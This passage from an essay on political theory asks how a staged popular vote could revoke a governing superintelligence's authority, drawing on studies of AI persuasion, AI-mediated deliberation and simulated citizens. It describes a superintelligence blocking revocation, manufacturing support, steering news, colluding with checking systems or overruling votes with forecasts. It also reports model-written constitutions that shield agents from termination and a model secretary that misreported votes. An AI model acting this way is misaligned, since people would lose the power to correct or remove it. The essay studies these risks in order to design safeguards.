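A simple calculation shows how strongly passing all four stages indicates a settled judgment, and how much weaker that evidence becomes if somebody can influence the stages. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

Suppose a majority wants to revoke the superintelligence's authority, and the majority's view is equally likely to be settled or fleeting. A settled majority passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a fleeting one with probability 0.4. Assume too that the stages are independent for each kind of majority, so passing one by luck makes the next no easier to pass.

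- A settled majority passes all four stages with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656.
- A fleeting majority passes all four with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.026.
- A majority that has passed is therefore about 26 times as likely to be settled as fleeting, which makes the probability that it is settled 96 percent.

Passing all four tests is strong evidence of a settled majority, even though each test is fairly weak. However, 34 percent of settled majorities fail at least one of them.

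If an interested party can carry a false majority through every stage with probability 0.3, a false majority passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.026, or about 0.318, nearly all of it due to the interference. The same four passes then support odds of only about 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. Even a 5 percent chance of successful interference would cut the odds from 26 to 1 to about 9 to 1, and at a chance of about 65 percent, passing the stages would be no evidence of a settled judgment.

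The obvious remedy is to add more stages, but it doesn't work.

| Number of stages | Settled majorities that pass | Chance that a majority that passed is settled, without interference | The same chance, with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 69% | 61% |
| 2 | 81% | 84% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 92% | 68% |
| 4 | 66% | 96% | 67% |
| 8 | 43% | 99.8% | 59% |

Extra stages filter out unsettled majorities that passed earlier stages by luck. They don't protect against a party that can influence every stage, and each one also rejects some settled majorities. With these numbers, interference makes every stage after the third slightly counterproductive. Extra stages provide more evidence only when their errors are independent, and errors can be correlated even if nobody coordinates them, as when Roosevelt's personal popularity helped him in every election.

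A superintelligence that wanted to keep its power would have more reason to block a settled majority for revocation than to manufacture a false one. Without interference, there is a 26 percent chance that a majority that fails was settled. If the superintelligence could stop half of the settled majorities that would otherwise have passed, that chance would rise to 41 percent, and a failed revocation would be much weaker evidence of whether people wanted to keep their ruler. A false majority for revocation is more likely to come from a rival AI system, or from governments that hope to recover their old powers. But the superintelligence could manufacture support for itself if its grant came up for renewal.

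### How well AI systems persuade people

The 0.3 figure is a guess, but there is now good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then talked for about 14 minutes with a human persuader or a leading AI model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

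The researchers found some of the human persuaders through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

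| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the AI still did better. The models normally wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

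Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. Unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while slowed models made about 12, and the average number of claims closely tracked how persuasive each group was. Accuracy mattered less, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

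This is a problem for the stage of mobilised deliberation, which assumes that people who hear both sides can tell a good case from a bad one. If a large number of claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true, an opponent can have a fair chance to speak and still lose to whoever can say more. Limiting how fast and how much an AI system may write to voters could be a practical safeguard, since it would have removed the AI's advantage in these experiments.

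The fourth experiment tested behaviour. After talking with an AI model or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The most important result for a staged process is that the effects mostly faded within months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

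Ackerman's insistence on repeated votes is a reasonable defence against a single burst of persuasion, even a very skilled one, because most of the effect of a 14-minute conversation would fade between two votes held four years apart. The defence is much weaker against a superintelligence that ran schools, clinics and news services, because it could talk with every voter each week for the whole decade. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions they could not answer.

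The superintelligence could also know each voter very well, though it is unclear how much this would help it persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on personalised messages. One study found that tailoring a message to the reader's psychology made it significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg's group found only small effects.

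### When AI helps people deliberate

AI can also improve a debate. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, review the experiments on it, which several of them had helped to run. The system works as follows:

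1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to choose which to show.
4. The members rank the statements they see and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the members vote again.

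Participants preferred these statements to the ones human mediators wrote, and the groups ended less divided than they began. The revised statements did show one sign of bias: they gave minority views more than their proportional weight. That bias may be welcome in a mediator, but it shows that a system can tilt a result even when participants are pleased with it.

Another test is whether AI changes opinions the way good discussion does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts, argues in small groups and then retakes a survey. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with one of six AI models, which were not instructed to persuade anyone. On average, their opinions moved in directions similar to those seen in four earlier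 deliberative polls on the same proposals. People who talked with the models about travel instead showed no such pattern.

The deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, a benefit of real deliberation that the conversations with AI did not produce. A person talking alone with an AI may learn the same facts as a person in a group, but without having to answer somebody who disagrees.

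*DeliberationBench* distinguishes influence from manipulation. Ackerman wants people to hear the opposing case, and a superintelligence with thirty years of records might make that case better than anyone. A voter who changes her mind because of true and relevant information has not been manipulated. People also influence each other when they deliberate. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three large deliberative polls, finds that the support people voice for a proposal during discussion strongly predicts how opinions change, especially when they justify it well.

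But the method needs a comparison group whose discussions the AI did not shape. Researchers can still find such people, or use polls from before the technology spread. After three decades under a superintelligence, researchers might have nobody left to compare with.

Many people may also avoid deliberation that AI helps to run. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites research on 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in such deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. In a vote on removing a superintelligence, the sceptics would be one of the two sides. If the process drove them away, it would lose much of the opposition that gives the result its value.

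### From these experiments to a superintelligence

None of these experiments involved a superintelligence, and the differences do not all point the same way.

Some suggest that the experiments exaggerate the danger. The participants were paid volunteers talking with a stranger about policies they might rarely think about. Most people would hold firmer views about a government they had lived under for thirty years. They would also know that the superintelligence had a stake in the answer, since its role in government depended on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but such a label does not disclose that kind of stake.

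The experiments may understate a superintelligence's influence. It would by definition persuade better than the models in these studies, and it would not need to rely on persuasion. It could decide which news people saw first, or let services falter in places where the revocation campaign was strong. Experiments that measure how an argument affects a willing listener cannot detect that kind of influence.

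Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when everyone has equal access to the same persuasive systems, power moves to whoever supplies them, because the supplier can decide which positions people can use its models to argue for. This is a problem for the common reply that the two sides' efforts would cancel out because both would have AI. Under a governing superintelligence, the supplier might be the ruler itself, and the revocation campaign would then have to write its speeches with its opponent's help or without AI.

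We therefore cannot determine from these experiments what number should replace 0.3, but they make a number close to zero hard to defend, at least for a system that wants to interfere. A benevolent ruler might leave the debate alone, but an observer cannot count on that when voters may doubt that the ruler is benevolent.

### A judge in its own cause

One argument for letting the superintelligence decide whether a revocation was valid is that it would have the best records and be best able to detect fraud. The usual objection is an old legal maxim, which James Madison repeated in *Federalist 10* (1787): "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause". Madison's reason was that the man's interest would bias his judgment.

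Even a benevolent superintelligence with no selfish interest in office could reject a majority for its removal. Suppose it sincerely believes that it governs well, and before any vote is 99 percent sure that such a majority would be fleeting. It then watches the movement pass all four stages without interference. By the same arithmetic as before, it should still be about 79 percent sure that the majority is fleeting. It could reject the result honestly and with correct reasoning, and the better it thought its record was, the more evidence it would demand.

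A certifier should therefore check only whether the steps took place, without bringing in its own opinion of the outcome. This is especially hard for a ruler, because it has an opinion about the outcome every day it governs.

Kolt warns that AI agents could make legal doctrine more malleable. An experiment in *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) offers a small illustration. Models from six families held 40 simulated assemblies, each of which drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each assembly, one model played all the parts, including an idealist, a libertarian and a supposedly neutral secretary.

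Nearly every constitution the assemblies wrote protected agents from arbitrary termination. Eighty-six clauses dealt with ending an agent, but only 18 specified who could do it. Another 27 required due process or something similar without specifying who would provide it. The secretary also misreported some of the votes.

This is weak evidence about motives. The researchers had asked for a constitution for AI agents, so protection from termination was an obvious provision, and they note that the debate format left little room for procedural detail. It is better evidence of a drafting fault, because a revocation clause that guarantees a "fair process" without specifying who judges fairness would give the decision to whoever already holds power.

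There are three main alternatives to letting the superintelligence judge, and each has its own weakness.

Human certifiers lack the interest an AI system would have in the result, and people who lose a vote can question them, appeal to them or replace them. But they are few and can be persuaded. A court of fifteen judges would be a much easier target than several billion voters. Expertise might not protect them much. In the persuasion experiments, knowing more about an issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only from 7.0 points to 5.4. Humans are most reliable when the task needs no expertise, such as counting paper ballots in thousands of halls with both sides watching.

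Several AI systems could check one another and the ruler. If three systems each judge correctly nine times in ten and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 97 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90 percent however many systems there are. The stages also need independent errors, and present systems do not meet this condition very well. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, six models from different companies affected people's opinions in strikingly similar ways. The constitutional assemblies showed more variety, since one family of models gave half its clauses to freedom of thought and expression and another gave only 12 percent. But every family's drafts protected agents from arbitrary termination, the subject on which a certifier of revocation would most need independent judgment.

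The other systems' independence would be even harder to secure if the superintelligence had built or trained them. It might also be able to communicate with them without people noticing.

A rule written beforehand can't be persuaded or replaced during the campaign. If it ends the grant after two successful votes, no one has to decide whether the people really meant to end it. But because the rule depends only on vote totals and dates, the grant would end even if an outside party had manufactured the majority. It would also continue if a settled majority narrowly fell short because the ruler misled people. Whoever writes the rule would also have to foresee methods of influence that nobody has invented yet.

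The least bad arrangement is probably for a fixed rule to determine the result, people to count the votes, and several AI systems to look for fraud. The systems should publish what they find before the vote, so that voters can take it into account. If they could annul the result afterwards, they would become the certifier, and trust in the result would depend on their independence.

### Predicting what the people would decide

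All of these arrangements use people's actions to test whether they have reached a settled judgment. If a superintelligence could accurately predict what people would decide after years of reflection, it could act on the prediction at once, without waiting to see what they do.

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. He was looking for a way to give a very powerful system a goal that did not freeze its programmers' moral opinions. In a later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he describes a system that would do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. The system would act to the extent that most people,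 extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things.

In a mailing list message that same year, Yudkowsky explained that this collective volition would itself be the function that made decisions about the AI's code, rather than something outside the AI that the AI would try to satisfy. It could choose to replace the AI with something else. On that design, a revocation would not need a movement or a vote, because the superintelligence would remove itself if humanity would on reflection want it gone.

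Yudkowsky proposed the idea as a goal for an AI system, so using it to certify a vote stretches it. He recommends it only to people who are extremely confident they can align a system with a complicated target. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the 2004 text obsolete almost as soon as he published it. But the underlying idea is a serious rival to dualism, and Ackerman provides some of the support for it.

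Dualists rank a considered decision above a casual one. If ten years of argument give a decision more authority than an afternoon's thought, perfect reflection would presumably give it even more. Ackerman's stages are a crude way to detect reflection. They take a decade, miss people who are too busy or frightened to take part, and, in the illustrative calculation, reject a third of the settled majorities they are meant to recognise. Ackerman himself says that people who could show pure motives directly would not need the stages. A superintelligence might be able to see everyone's motives.

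The first difficulty is whether anyone can make such predictions. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested current models against South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

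| Share in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

All six models finished with a majority on the wrong side, so a committee of them would have unanimously certified the opposite of what the panel decided. Every model gave the correct outcome when the researchers asked for it directly, so ignorance alone does not explain the error.

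The simulated citizens also changed their minds in a suspicious way. When the same team ran debates on other Korean policy questions, groups in five of six models ended in nearly the same place even if their members could not see one another's arguments. In the reactor test, agents were less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no source. Between 81 and 93 percent changed sides when the researchers presented the argument as the agent's own earlier statement. Much of the change in opinion did not depend on agents listening to one another, even though the transcripts looked like deliberation, with reasons on both sides and polite replies.

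The test disadvantaged the models in some ways. They had only five facts about each person, the real citizens met for three days with experts and moderators, and the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off. A superintelligence would know far more and think far better, so the result cannot show that it would fail. The result does show that the fluency of a simulated public debate is no evidence of its accuracy, and that checking its accuracy requires comparing it with a real public.

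*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) shows another gap between a simulated public and a real one. It describes a website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then writes opinions on new topics. The opinions that agents wrote by themselves resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, although the researchers had only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The models' own tendencies seem to have replaced some of the differences between users.

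In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated lawmakers state their positions once and keep them throughout, while an AI mediator looks for a statement they can agree on. This may be a good way to find a compromise, but since the lawmakers' positions are fixed, it cannot show what they would have concluded after hearing one another.

The simulated constitutional assemblies also failed to provide reliable opposition, which matters even more for Ackerman's test. In half of them, Ricaud and Galushko included a character called the Hegemon, whose role was to oppose the others. In two of the six model families, the Hegemon voted for every proposal. Even where it did resist, the researchers found no effect on the finished text, partly because one vote could not defeat a clause. Ackerman's third stage depends on opponents who might win, so a simulated opponent that gives in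 because the model tends toward agreement cannot provide that test.

### A forecast and a decision

Better systems may remove most of these faults, but there would still be no agreed way to confirm that they had. *coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that nobody has a theory of what makes something capable of becoming wise, and that Yudkowsky's proposal does not supply one. A person who reads for a thousand years might become wiser or might only become stranger. Without such a theory, we cannot say which of two extrapolations of the same person is right.

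A good record of past predictions would not prove that the public's judgment is settled either. A superintelligence that forecasts every election correctly may understand voters well, or it may be steering them towards the results it forecast, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of understanding when it has more influence over them.

Extrapolation can also fail to produce an answer. One of the main problems the LessWrong Wiki lists is that human values may not converge. People who knew everything the superintelligence knew might still split 55 to 45 on whether to be governed by it, because some value self-government more than comfort. Yudkowsky's system acts only where most people would want the same things, and it is unclear whether 55 percent would be enough. An election produces an answer under a rule both sides knew beforehand.

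Even if all these problems disappeared and everyone had good reason to trust the prediction, a dualist could still object that a prediction is the wrong kind of thing to authorise a change. To use Ackerman's comparison with marriage, correctly predicting that two people would be happy together does not marry them. The superintelligence might learn from a prediction what everyone would conclude, but the citizens would not have shown each other anything.

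Abiri makes the related argument that AI has no place in any political community and so cannot take part in the discussion that makes authority legitimate among people who govern themselves. He adds that it is often impossible to inspect the reasoning behind an AI system's individual decisions. Both points apply to a machine that announces what the public would have said. Citizens who disagreed with it could not review the arguments against their view, because no debate would have taken place.

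When a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives may have to act on their best estimate of what he would want. If he wakes up and says something different, they should stop using that estimate, however well they know him. If he seems confused, they may wait and ask again. A public that can still campaign and vote is like the patient after he wakes, and the stages are roughly a way of waiting and asking again.

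The comparison also shows why predictions should not overrule votes. Suppose people vote for revocation twice over ten years, and the superintelligence predicts that they would change their minds if they understood its reasons. If the prediction prevails, no vote can remove the superintelligence unless it agrees, because it can always describe the voters as insufficiently reflective. An accurate forecast would sometimes favour revocation, as defenders of prediction can point out. But the people would then be relying on their ruler's accuracy, and they kept the right to revoke in case they no longer wished to rely on it.

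If the prediction was correct, then under the dualist position the voters would lose a good government that they would have kept had they understood it better, and some of them might suffer badly as a result. A person who cares only about outcomes could reasonably prefer to follow the forecast. The dualist has to say that a people is entitled to make that mistake, as Ackerman already says about unjust amendments.

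Prediction can still be useful if people keep the final decision. The Habermas Machine predicts how its users will vote only to choose which statements to show them, and the users then cast the votes themselves. In *Habermolt*, people can inspect, edit or withdraw whatever their agents have written, and a weekly email points out something the agent may have got wrong. Low and colleagues describe the general danger of representation as decisions made for people rather than by them, and they let users correct their agents to try to reduce it.

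A superintelligence could treat its forecasts in the same way. If it predicted that humanity would on reflection want to remove it, it could publish the forecast and its reasons, helping to open a debate that no movement had managed to start. If it predicted the opposite, it could publish that too, as one more argument for voters to consider. People might well give its forecasts great weight, which would be another way of influencing the vote.
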